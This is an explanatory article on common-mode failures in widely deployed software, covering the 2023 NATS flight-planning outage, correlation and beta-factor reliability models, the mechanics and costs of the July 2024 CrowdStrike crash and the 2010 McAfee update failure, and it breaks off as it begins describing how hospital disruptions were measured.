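# Common-mode failure when one narrow software system is deployed everywhere

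## Why identical copies turn small failures into large ones

In a common-mode failure, many copies or backups of a system fail together, in the same way and from one cause. Reactor designers have worried about such failures since at least the 1960s, because a backup gives no protection if it fails at the same moment as the system it backs up. The same problem arises wherever many people or organisations run the same software. If a security program crashes one office computer, someone loses half an hour. But CrowdStrike's security software did the same modest job on millions of computers, and when a faulty update crashed them in July 2024, airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations.

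A *narrow system* is software, with or without machine learning, that does one kind of task, such as filtering web traffic or ranking job applicants. Its *fleet* is all the running copies, which usually get their updates from one supplier. *Deployment breadth* means both how many copies run and what share of some function in society depends on them, and a fleet can be large by one measure and tiny by the other.

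The flight-planning system at NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, had two copies, a primary and a backup. On 28 August 2023 the primary received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The Independent reports that the plan contained two waypoints with the same code, DVL, which stood for both Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France. The software calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace well before entering it, raised a critical error and went into maintenance mode to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup, running the same software, then received the same plan and shut down too. Both were out within 20 seconds, according to the technology news site The Stack. Staff working by hand could process about 60 plans an hour instead of 800, and more than 700,000 passengers suffered delays or cancellations. The CAA's *Independent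 Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) examines the failure.

The NATS software had a *latent defect*, a fault that has no effect until particular conditions occur. *Failover*, the automatic transfer of work from a failed copy to a healthy one, sent the same flight plan to a second copy with the same defect. Manual processing was a *fallback*, another way of doing the job while the software is down, and had about a thirteenth of the normal capacity.

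Backups work well for machinery because machinery mostly has *independent failures*: one pump's breakdown doesn't change the chance that the next will break down. Software lacks this property. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a review from the British defence laboratory Dstl, points out that identical copies with identical inputs offer no protection against a software fault. Its examples include an earlier NATS outage with the same pattern and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose backup guidance unit had shut down moments before the active one for the same reason.

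### A shared defect, a shared dependency and a cascade

Copies can go down together in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In a shared-defect failure, every copy contains the same fault and something triggers it in all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the near-synonym "common-cause failure" for this, and its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) lists identical copies of software among the conditions that make a plant's digital controls vulnerable to it. The document also warns that normal testing can miss latent design defects. It distinguishes two possible effects, since the copies may all stop doing their job or may all do something nobody asked for.

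A *shared dependency* is a component or service that otherwise separate systems all need in order to work. Its failure can stop every copy even if the copies have no flaws, just as two pumps on one power supply both stop when the supply fails. In lecture notes on dependent failures, the reliability engineer Enrico Zio (2025) also classes this as a common-cause failure because it has a single root cause. But whether the fault is in the copies or in something they share matters a lot when choosing a safeguard, since rewriting the pump controller does not fix the power supply. Both kinds of risk appear in AI. Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* describes a European Systemic Risk Board study which warns that a small number of AI providers creates single points of failure, and separately that widespread use of similar models creates correlated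 exposures.

In a cascade, the failure of one part makes the next failure more likely. Zio describes several components sharing a load. When one fails, the others have to carry more, and another fails. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States happened this way. The parts in a cascade can differ from one another, and there is at least some time between the first failure and the last when an operator might step in.

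Real events can mix common-mode failures and cascades. At NATS, the second copy failed because it had the same defect as the first, not because of extra load, although the failure resembled a cascade in passing from one copy to the other. A backup with different code might have handled the two waypoints named DVL.

Identical copies fail together only if they share a trigger, and some triggers are local. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 that lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei in June 2020. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The faulty software had been through more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known case of the problem, so the defect disabled every copy on one aircraft without causing similar failures across the worldwide fleet. The most worrying triggers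 reach every copy at once, such as an update, a date, or a data file that all copies download. Suppliers can limit the reach of a bad update by *staged release*, sending it to a small share of copies first and to more only if no fault appears.

*Monoculture*, a term borrowed from farming, is the usual word for a population of users who mostly rely on the same software, model or supplier. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) retells the standard story of the Gros Michel banana, which growers planted almost everywhere until a disease destroyed it commercially, and traces the security version of the argument to Dan Geer. It also says that most claims about software diversity rested on common sense and intuition, because nobody had a proper way to measure it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) formally analyses the case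 where many decision-makers use one algorithm, and shows that this can make their decisions worse overall even without a sudden shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cautions that a quick analogy with agriculture shouldn't convince anyone that algorithmic monoculture is bad, and finds that some considerations favour it. That caution seems right, because the banana's fate isn't evidence about software, and the case has to rest on how software failures coincide and how much harm they do.

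### What correlation changes

If N copies each fail on a given day with probability p, the expected number of failures that day is Np. This holds no matter how closely the failures are linked, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

What changes is the spread. Let ρ be the correlation between any two copies: 0 if their failures are independent, 1 if they always fail on the same days. The variance of the number of failures is

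Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The part outside the square brackets is the variance of a single copy, p(1 − p), multiplied by N. The term with ρ comes from the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of copies, each of which adds ρp(1 − p). The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet size, so in a large fleet the pairs account for most of the variance, even when ρ is small.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 copies, each with a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. If failures are independent, about one copy fails on an average day, and on more than a third of days none do. The chance of ten or more failing on the same day is about one in ten million, or once in some 25,000 years, so a help desk that can handle ten broken copies would almost never be overwhelmed. If instead one shared cause accounts for every failure, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 copies fail together on one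 day in 1,000 and none fail on the other 999.

Between these extremes the spread rises quickly:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of daily failures | Effective number of independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 31.6 | 1 |

The last column is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], the number of independent copies whose failure rate would vary as much from day to day. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many copies someone adds.

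Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten copies carried as much information as roughly 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty carried as much as about 1.5. The ten-copy market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone at 70.2%. Across models from different families, the correlation fell to 0.40, at which ten forecasters carry as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, likewise found that different models make similar mistakes, especially the more accurate models. Buying from several suppliers may therefore provide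 less independence than the number of suppliers suggests.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measured ρ depends on the baseline chosen for "independent" behaviour and on which models and test items are sampled. If every forecaster misses the same hard question, Begin and colleagues' method counts that towards the correlation, whereas a baseline that allowed for difficulty would give a lower ρ. Their questions also came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which they say may raise ρ. This matters a little less for estimating total losses, because an input that is hard for every system still makes them all fail, whether or not the failures are counted as correlated.

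More seriously, even a correct ρ does not determine how many copies fail on the worst day. Two fleets could each have 1,000 copies, with p = 0.001 and ρ of about 0.1. In fleet A, a shock disables around 100 copies about once in 100 days. In fleet B, isolated failures occur at a rate of just under one a day, and all 1,000 copies fail together about once in 10,000 days. The fleets have the same average number of failures and nearly the same variance, but fleet B's worst day is ten times as bad. Because that day comes only about once every 27 years, an engineer who watched fleet B for a year would have about a 96% chance of seeing only isolated failures, and could reasonably conclude that the failures were independent.

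### The beta-factor model

Reactor engineers have to reason about systems like Fleet B, and they have a simple model for them. K. N. Fleming set it out in a General Atomic report in 1975, and returned to the analysis of dependent failures with Ali Mosleh and A. P. Kelley in 1983. A reactor's protection system has several redundant channels, each able to do the safety job alone. In the model, a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that strike every channel together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect only that channel.

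With k channels, all of them can fail in either of two ways. The shared cause may strike, with probability βp, or all k channels may happen to fail separately, with probability ((1 − β)p)^k. When p is small, the chance of losing everything is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)^k.

If each of two channels fails with probability p = 0.001, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures are shared, then both fail together with a probability of about one in 10,000. Shared failures contribute 0.0001 and coincident independent failures contribute 0.00000081. If all failures were independent, the probability would be one in a million. Sharing just a tenth of the failures therefore makes losing both channels about a hundred times as likely.

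A third channel barely helps. Independence would promise one in a billion, but the shared part is still 0.0001 and the total hardly moves. Once βp dominates, the only ways forward are to lower p itself or to lower β, by making the channels less alike or by cutting whatever ties them together. (β and ρ are close relatives here. For small p they are almost the same number.)

Apostolakis (1975) reached a similar conclusion in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, published the same year as Fleming's report. For a typical reactor protection system, the calculated probability of failure was orders of magnitude higher than it would be from chance failures alone.

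Analysts can estimate β for valves and diesel generators by counting past failures and seeing how many came in groups. They have since moved to models with more parameters, which allow for a cause that disables two channels of four. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a version that includes the causes of failure in the estimate. A 2025 NRC report notes that uncertainty about which components belong in a common group can also lead analysts to overstate the danger. Counting mostly doesn't work for software, because each serious defect tends to cause one failure and then get fixed. The value 0.1 above is only an illustration. If two copies run the same code on the same input, β for a software fault is close to 1, so the formula gives roughly p and the backup adds almost no protection. Experiments with independent programmers have found that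 even separately written programs do not bring β to zero.

### Why losses grow faster than the number of failed copies

In practice, the five-hundredth failure on a given day usually does more harm than the first, although we have counted each failure equally so far.

One reason is that the sites that could cover for a failed one fail at the same time. A pharmacy whose ordering system has crashed can send its customers to another pharmacy nearby, unless that pharmacy runs the same system. Suppose each of 1,000 sites has 10% spare capacity. If up to 90 fail, the rest can take over their work, and the public notices little more than queues. If more than 90 fail, some work does not get done. Independent failures at the rate in the earlier example would almost never exceed that limit, but a failure that hits every site exceeds it immediately.

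The other reason is that copies that fail together must wait in line for repair. Suppose a crew can fix ten copies an hour, one after another. If 1,000 copies fail one at a time over several years, each is down for six minutes and the total downtime is 100 copy-hours. If the same 1,000 fail together, the last one is down for 100 hours and the total is about 50,000 copy-hours, 500 times as much. In general, n simultaneous failures with a crew that repairs r copies an hour produce about n²/2r copy-hours of downtime, so doubling the number of failures quadruples the downtime.

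After every big storm, electricity companies have outages waiting for repair crews. The customer-hours lost are the area between two curves, one counting outages as they occur and the other counting repairs. *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data (2020)* observes that the repair curve depends largely on the crews a utility has available. *Resiliency metrics quantifying emergency response in a distribution system (2025)* describes one event with 850 outages, up to 501 of them at the same time. The response took 72,264 crew-hours, or 85 per outage, and customers went without power for a combined 753,380 hours. These numbers don't transfer to software, because storm damage is physical and crews have to travel to fix it, but software failures that happen together also have to wait their turn to be fixed.

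Software repairs often depend on a handful of people who understand the fault. BNN Bloomberg reported that at NATS, an expert needed 90 minutes to reach the site and it took three hours to identify the right people to help. The engineer then turned out not to know the system's fault message.

If loss rises faster than the number of failures, bunching the failures raises the expected loss as well as its spread, an effect the formula Np does not capture. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* makes this argument for attacks on company networks. Ordinary diversification, as in a share portfolio, leaves the expected loss unchanged and so appeals only to the risk-averse. In the paper's model, machines with the same software fail together and take longer to repair, so even a company that cares only about its average loss does better with a mix of software.

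However, if the supplier can repair every copy remotely with one corrected file, nobody has to queue for repairs, and a uniform fleet may recover faster than a mixed one that needs a different fix for each version. This depends on the failed copies still being able to receive the file.

### Expected loss and consequence ceiling

*Expected loss* is the average loss over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The *consequence ceiling* is the largest loss a system's failure could cause before people stop or repair it. In the example of 1,000 copies, the expected number of failures is the same whether the copies fail independently or from a fully shared cause. But the practical ceiling is around ten failures in a day if they fail independently, and the whole fleet if they share the cause. Independent copies could all fail on the same day by coincidence, but the probability has some 3,000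 zeros after the decimal point.

Insurers encounter the difference between expected and maximum loss early, because their premiums cover the expected loss but the maximum can bankrupt them. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the US Senate that "traditional insurance relies on uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools", and that correlated losses from AI would be hard to price (Kalinich (2025), in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*). According to Tom's Hardware, he also said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not an upstream failure that produces a thousand losses at once. Brokers have an interest in new kinds of cover, but his point about correlated losses holds regardless.

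Better engineering makes failures rarer, but the worst one is just as bad. A supplier with one product can put all its testing effort into it, and might well get the probability of failure down to a tenth of what several smaller rivals would manage. That cuts the expected number of failures by a factor of ten, but all the identical copies can still fail at once.

Nuclear regulators are familiar with this problem. NRC guidance states that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a software common-cause failure is, so reviewers assess what would happen to the plant if one occurred. Similarly, a system is *containable* if its worst failure causes a loss that society can absorb and repair. Narrowness helps with that, since the failure of a program that only sorts flight plans is mostly limited to that task, and some proposals to restrict advanced AI exempt narrow systems for roughly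 this reason. But narrowness limits only what each copy can do, not how many copies fail at once or whether anyone still has a working substitute. This raises the question of whether regulators should judge a narrow AI by a single copy or by all the copies in use.

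## How one CrowdStrike file crashed 8.5 million computers

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 came from a common programming mistake, in which a program tried to read the twenty-first item in a list of twenty. The program ran in the part of Windows where such a mistake stops the whole machine, and CrowdStrike had just sent the file that triggered it to customers around the world. More than 8.5 million Windows computers went down, according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned*.

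The program was CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, which customers install on every computer they want to protect. The sensor continuously records what other programs do, such as starting processes or writing files, and searches that record for combinations of actions that suggest an attack. Depending on the customer's settings, it raises an alert or blocks the activity.

### Why the sensor runs in the kernel

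The *kernel* is the core of an operating system, and controls memory, files and hardware for all other software. Ordinary applications run outside it, in *user mode*, where Windows gives each one its own area of memory. If a word processor tries to read from an address that doesn't exist, Windows closes it and the user might lose a document. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". The kernel has nothing beneath it to close faulty code safely. When kernel code reads from a bad address, the operating system's own data may be corrupt, so Windows halts the machine and shows the blue error screen.

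Security companies accept this risk because a *driver*, a program that runs in the kernel, can observe activity across the whole computer. It can start early enough to catch malware that loads before any application, and even an attacker with administrator privileges will find it hard to switch off. It may also handle heavy network traffic faster. Falcon had four drivers on the Windows machine that Microsoft examined. Many other companies also use drivers. *Bob and Alice in Kernel Land Part 2* counts 2,069 Windows drivers and links at least 1,608 of them to security products.

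Microsoft recommends that security products use a small kernel component only to collect data and enforce decisions, and run everything else in user mode, including the code that reads new detection files. It had already moved its own code for reading font files out of the kernel. Microsoft sells a rival product, Defender, so it isn't a neutral judge of CrowdStrike's design. But Falcon's driver did process its detection rules in the kernel, and crashed there.

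### Two ways to update a sensor

CrowdStrike updated Falcon by two routes, which it treated very differently. One, the *sensor release*, replaced the program itself. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company ran each release on its own computers first, then gave it to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could install the newest version or stay one or two versions behind, and could set this separately for different groups of machines.

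*Rapid Response Content* let CrowdStrike's engineers respond quickly to new attack techniques. They could write rules for detecting a technique and send them out in a small file, without changing the program. These files went to all customers without a staged release, so even a customer who stayed two versions behind on the program got the newest rules straight away.

CrowdStrike says that such a file holds configuration data and is "not code or a kernel driver", while The Stack writes of computers "dynamically loading code in the kernel". CrowdStrike is technically right, since the file had no instructions for the processor. But its rules determined which values a kernel driver would look up, so a new file could make the driver follow a path that nobody had tested. Whether an update is code or data is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that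 led to mass IT outage* notes that, before the outage, the company did not put these files through the same tests and reviews as its software updates.

The July file held what CrowdStrike calls behavioural heuristics, which are patterns its engineers had written to describe suspicious activity. It contained no trained model. Falcon includes machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike ships them in sensor releases, which went through the slower, staged process. The outage is therefore evidence about how suppliers update a fleet, and provides little evidence about the reliability of machine learning. However, a supplier could send out a retrained model by an equally fast route.

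### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its Windows sensor, with a new feature for detecting attackers who misuse *named pipes*, which are channels that programs on the same computer use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the feature worked and failed.

The feature used a *template type*, a blank form built into the sensor with a fixed set of fields for information that a rule might need. An engineer fills in the form with patterns to create a *template instance*, which describes one behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike sends out the instances in numbered *channel files*, and the instances for named pipes went into Channel File 291. On each computer, the sensor's Content Interpreter compares the patterns with what programs are doing.

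The form had 21 fields, but the code that collected the information supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect for almost five months. CrowdStrike sent out the first named-pipe instance on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April. In all four, the twenty-first field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the interpreter never had to look up the missing value.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more instances, one of which had a specific pattern in the twenty-first field. Each computer that received the new file saved it to disk and loaded the rules. It then crashed the next time Windows notified the driver about a named pipe, which happens routinely.

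The interpreter received its input as a list of 20 memory addresses, each leading to one value. To get a twenty-first value, it read one place past the end of the list, a mistake programmers call an *out-of-bounds read*. The data that happened to be there was not a valid address, but it passed the driver's test for empty addresses because it wasn't empty. The driver then tried to read from memory that did not exist, and Windows halted the machine.

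CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to cope with faulty content. Programs usually do this with an exception handler, a block of code that catches an error and lets the program continue. But an exception handler can't protect against this type of crash, according to the Windows debugger's description of it, which CrowdStrike reproduces.

Most of this account comes from CrowdStrike, the company responsible. Dustin Childs, who works for the competitor Trend Micro, told TechTarget that CrowdStrike had responded fairly well to the crisis but probably wasn't being completely open about the causes. The crash itself is well established, though. Microsoft studied crash reports from customers' machines and found an out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's driver, with Channel File 291 present, but did not trace how the file caused the read. The main evidence for that step is a memory dump that CrowdStrike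 published, which shows 20 valid addresses followed by an invalid one. There is little evidence for the history of the tests beyond CrowdStrike's own statements.

### Why the checks missed it

CrowdStrike's Content Validator checked new files before release by comparing each one with the written definition of its template type. The definition listed 21 fields, so a pattern in the twenty-first field was valid. The engineers also wrote their patterns on a screen generated from the same definition. No step compared the definition with the code that supplied the values, even when CrowdStrike built the sensor.

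The tests had a different gap. During development, CrowdStrike ran a fixed set of 12 automated test cases with hand-selected data, and every instance in them had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. The stress test on 5 March covered a variety of operating systems and workloads, but used an instance that would match any possible value. CrowdStrike lists the four successful releases in March and April among its reasons for going ahead in July, but they provided no evidence about the twenty-first field because none of them used it.

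Microsoft's driver certification was unlikely to catch the problem. CrowdStrike submits each new sensor release to Microsoft's Windows Hardware Quality Labs programme, which runs its own tests. The sensor is tested with the channel files that exist at the time. A file written months later can change what the certified driver does without any new certification.

CrowdStrike's many checks had the same blind spots, much as the backup at NATS had the same defect as the primary. The company had also left out the simplest check, loading the actual file on an ordinary Windows computer before sending it out. The Stack points out that it relied on the validator instead of testing updates on real machines. A single test computer would almost certainly have crashed as soon as a program created a named pipe.

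### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney, and withdrew it at 05:27. If 8.5 million machines received it in that time, the average was about 109,000 a minute. Computers that were off or disconnected for the whole period were not affected, nor were Macs, Linux machines or Windows computers with a sensor older than version 7.11.

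Staying a version or two behind probably protected few customers. Version 7.11, which contained the latent defect, had been available for 142 days, so many cautious customers would have had it or something newer by July. Its staged release hadn't exposed the defect because the trigger didn't exist yet. The trigger then arrived in a faster kind of update that customers didn't control.

After CrowdStrike withdrew the file, a healthy computer connecting at 05:30 got a working version, but a computer that had crashed at 04:30 still had the bad file on its disk. When that computer restarted, Windows loaded Falcon's driver early so that the driver could catch malware that also starts early. The driver read the bad file, Windows notified it about a named pipe, and the computer crashed again.

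A crashed computer could recover on its own only if it downloaded the replacement file from CrowdStrike in the short time between starting up and crashing again. Some may have done this after several restarts. On many others, someone had to remove the faulty file by hand, which made recovery slow.

### McAfee's update of April 2010

A very similar failure had happened fourteen years earlier. On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released update 5958 to its virus definitions, the data its program used to recognise malware. The US government's computer emergency team warned in *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (US-CERT, 2010) that the program then mistook a legitimate Windows file for a virus. The file was svchost.exe, which many parts of Windows run through. Krebs on Security (2010) noted that malware often injects itself into it too, so an antivirus program has good reason to watch it.

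McAfee's program quarantined the file, so Windows could no longer use it. Computers restarted over and over, and some showed the blue error screen, according to an alert from Microsoft (2010). Others kept running but lost their network connection. The problem seemed to affect only Windows XP with Service Pack 3, then a very common version.

In DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, one administrator reported about 100 machines stuck in a restart loop. Another said the update had disabled the computers of almost all of the 600 users in the company's head office and call centres, and that somebody had to visit each machine to fix it. These individual reports don't show how many computers were affected in total. McAfee said in a statement, printed in Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*, that the error could cause "moderate to significant performance issues",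 which understated the problem for computers that wouldn't start.

McAfee removed the faulty update and issued a small extra file to suppress the false alarm. After installing it, administrators could restore svchost.exe from quarantine, according to *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. As with CrowdStrike, though, a machine that couldn't start or reach the network couldn't download the fix.

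The two bugs were different. Falcon crashed in 2024 because of a programming error, whereas McAfee's program worked as designed in 2010 but with bad data. The McAfee failure is of the kind the NRC describes in which all the copies do something nobody asked for. A bounds check, which stops a program from reading past the end of a list, would have prevented the Falcon crash, and a better virus definition would have prevented the McAfee failure, but neither fix would have prevented both. In both cases, though, a security company automatically sent new detection data to a large fleet of computers, the data disabled them, and withdrawing it could not bring them back.

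### CrowdStrike's repairs

CrowdStrike dealt with most of the gaps within a month. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) and the root cause analysis, both dated 6 August 2024, describe the work that was complete by then and the work still to come:

| Gap | Repair | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| No check that the sensor's code supplied as many values as the template had fields | A check in the tool that builds the sensor | In use from 27 July |
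| The interpreter could read past the end of the list | A bounds check while the sensor runs | Written by 25 July, general release due 9 August |
| The sensor supplied 20 values | It supplies 21 | General release due 9 August |
| The validator relied on the wrong number of fields | A comparison with the values that the sensor really supplies | Due 19 August |
| Tests used wildcards | Tests with a specific pattern in every field, and a test of every new instance | Complete by 6 August |
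| New rules went to everyone at once | Staged release | Complete by 6 August |
| Customers could not delay new rules | Settings for when and where to install them | First version available by 6 August |

As a stopgap, the company also changed the validator so that it would accept only a wildcard in the twenty-first field.

Supplying the missing value fixes this one template, while the bounds check also keeps the interpreter from crashing on a similar mismatch in another file. CrowdStrike used its new build check to look for the same mistake in every other template type, on all platforms, and found none.

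None of that would help with a file like McAfee's, in which every field is valid but the rule is wrong, though staged release could. CrowdStrike releases files to successive groups of computers, which it calls rings, and waits between rings to collect data on crashes, false alarms and performance. A customer who uses the settings to delay a new rule by a day goes without its protection for that day. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code, and they began with the parts involved in the outage.

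### Moving security software out of the kernel

CrowdStrike could repair its own product, but hundreds of other companies also had drivers in the Windows kernel. Microsoft met with the main companies at a summit in September 2024, and has since changed Windows and its rules for them.

The first change was to the rules for security companies in the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a forum whose members get technical help and access to special features of Windows. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) reports that since 1 April 2025, members have had to meet new requirements to keep the right to have their antivirus drivers signed. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), these include releasing updates gradually, in rings, monitoring the effects, and testing incident response plans. CrowdStrike was not releasing its detection rules gradually in July 2024, but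 it says in the same article that it meets all the new standards.

In August 2025 Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery to deal with the restart loop. When Windows repeatedly fails to start, the computer falls back to a small separate system, the Windows Recovery Environment. That system can now download Microsoft's repair for a widespread fault, such as an instruction to remove a bad file. This might have saved a great deal of manual work in 2024. However, Microsoft switched it on by default only for Windows 11 Home. Administrators have to enable it on the Pro and Enterprise editions, which large organisations tend to use. In November 2025 it still worked only over wired networks, with support for company Wi-Fi to follow.

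The largest change is the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products do much of their work from user mode. Windows notifies the product about files, processes and changes to system settings, and blocks an activity if the product's rules require it. The platform also includes a way to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup. Microsoft began a private trial in mid-2025 and made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, as it announced in *What's next*.

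If Falcon's interpreter had been running in user mode in July 2024, the bad read would have stopped Falcon but left Windows running, so airlines and hospitals could have carried on working. Millions of computers would still have lost some or all of their protection at the same moment, which could have been serious if attackers had noticed in time. Moving the software to user mode reduces the damage from each failure but doesn't make the failures independent.

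The move has barely begun. Microsoft lists eight products that will use the platform, and only two, from Bitdefender and Sophos, have dates in 2026. CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft also expects to have a preview version for its own Defender. The platform is optional. In 2025 CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* described the early version as an alternative to kernel mode for companies that wanted one, and Microsoft has said it will keep supporting other companies' kernel drivers. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" customers already have. That suggests Falcon will keep at least one driver in the kernel, and the damage a bad file could still do will depend on what CrowdStrike leaves there.

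The platform also has its own kernel component. *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), a pseudonymous researcher's reverse-engineering of it, describes a Microsoft driver that runs rules uploaded by security products. Detection rules can therefore still reach the kernel from outside, as they did in Channel File 291, but Microsoft's code now processes them. The driver is written in Rust, a programming language that by default checks for reads past the end of a list, which makes that mistake less likely to recur. But security products that used to rely on separate drivers will all depend on this one, and a defect in it could affect the customers of several companies at once.

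## What the CrowdStrike outage cost, and why recovery was slow

The 8.5 million computers that crashed were less than one percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Microsoft attributed the wide damage to CrowdStrike's use by "enterprises that run many critical services". CrowdStrike sells Falcon to organisations, so few home computers have it, but it ran on a large share of the computers that airlines, banks and hospitals need to operate.

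CrowdStrike did not dominate the security software market. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that it had a 15% share in 2023. S&P Global cites an estimate of 20% from the reinsurance broker Acrisure Re, which also said that CrowdStrike worked with half of the Fortune 500, the 500 American companies with the highest revenue.

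The damage varied enormously between industries. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, estimated how many Fortune 500 companies the outage hit and what they lost. Cyber Daily and Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* give parts of the breakdown, and Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) adds the figure for manufacturing:

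| Sector | Share of Fortune 500 companies hit | Estimated direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 100% | $860 million |
| Healthcare | About 75% | $1.94 billion |
| Banking and finance | About 75% of banks | $1.15 billion |
| Manufacturing | 5% | $36 million |

The six airlines, with a combined annual revenue of $187.1 billion, lost the equivalent of about 40 hours of revenue. The 130 manufacturers, with $3.4 trillion, lost less than six minutes' worth. The outage didn't affect most of the manufacturers, and those it did hit lost only about $6 million each, compared with $143 million per airline. One likely reason is that a factory that stops on a Friday can often make up the output the following week, whereas an airline can't sell seats on Friday's flights once the day has passed.

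### What the loss estimates leave out

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts direct losses at $5.4 billion, the figure given in most accounts of the outage. This total covers lost revenue and extra expenses across all sectors of the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft. The average loss per affected company was $43.6 million, which implies that the outage affected about 124 companies, or a quarter of the list.

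Parametrix published this loss estimate on 24 July, five days after the outage, when Delta Air Lines had only just stopped cancelling flights in large numbers and no company had accounts for the period. The estimate came from a model that combined Parametrix's records of past cloud service performance with live monitoring of some 6,000 technology businesses. It might be right to within a factor of two, but it is not precise enough for the decimal place to be meaningful.

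The total also excludes companies based outside the United States, smaller American companies, governments, and the many hospitals that belong to charities and universities. It doesn't count the time lost by passengers who slept on airport floors. But when a traveller gave up on one airline and paid another, the first airline's loss was the second's gain, so adding up companies' losses can overstate the loss to the whole economy. The omissions are probably larger than this overstatement, and the worldwide loss was probably well above $5.4 billion, but we can't tell by how much from the estimates here.

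Parametrix expected cyber insurance to pay only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and their policies have low limits. The broker Guy Carpenter and the risk modeller CyberCube also estimated that the vast majority of the damage would be uninsured (Gorelick, 2024). Some claims were still in dispute two years later. In July 2026, ch-aviation reports, United Airlines sued one of the eight insurers in its cyber programme for $5 million, saying the other seven had not refused to pay. The insurer replied that third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

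Later figures are for single companies. Mealey's' *Insurer, Airline File Dueling Coverage Complaints Over CrowdStrike Outage* (2026) reports that United claims tens of millions of dollars in lost business. Delta claims more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* puts the company's own costs, after insurance, at $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the year after. Another $18.1 million followed by the end of April 2026. The total, about $196 million, is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate for the Fortune 500 alone. CrowdStrike has so far paid for only a small part of the damage, even if this total leaves out the cost of what it calls commitment packages, which it offered to customers.

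Jonathan Hatzor, Parametrix's chief executive, said the outage showed both how large a cyber loss can be and where its limits lie. The claim about limits seems too strong, because one event can't rule out a larger loss. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, most of America was asleep at the time, and the crash left customers' data intact. A similar mistake could easily be worse on all three counts. Parametrix's own *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* warns insurers not to model future cloud failures on this event alone.

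### Hospitals, measured from outside

No American organization continuously tracks which hospitals' computers are working. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) therefore checked them from outside the hospitals. Their team at the University of California, San Diego was already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks, so it had two weeks of normal readings from before 19 July, and it kept scanning for two weeks afterwards.

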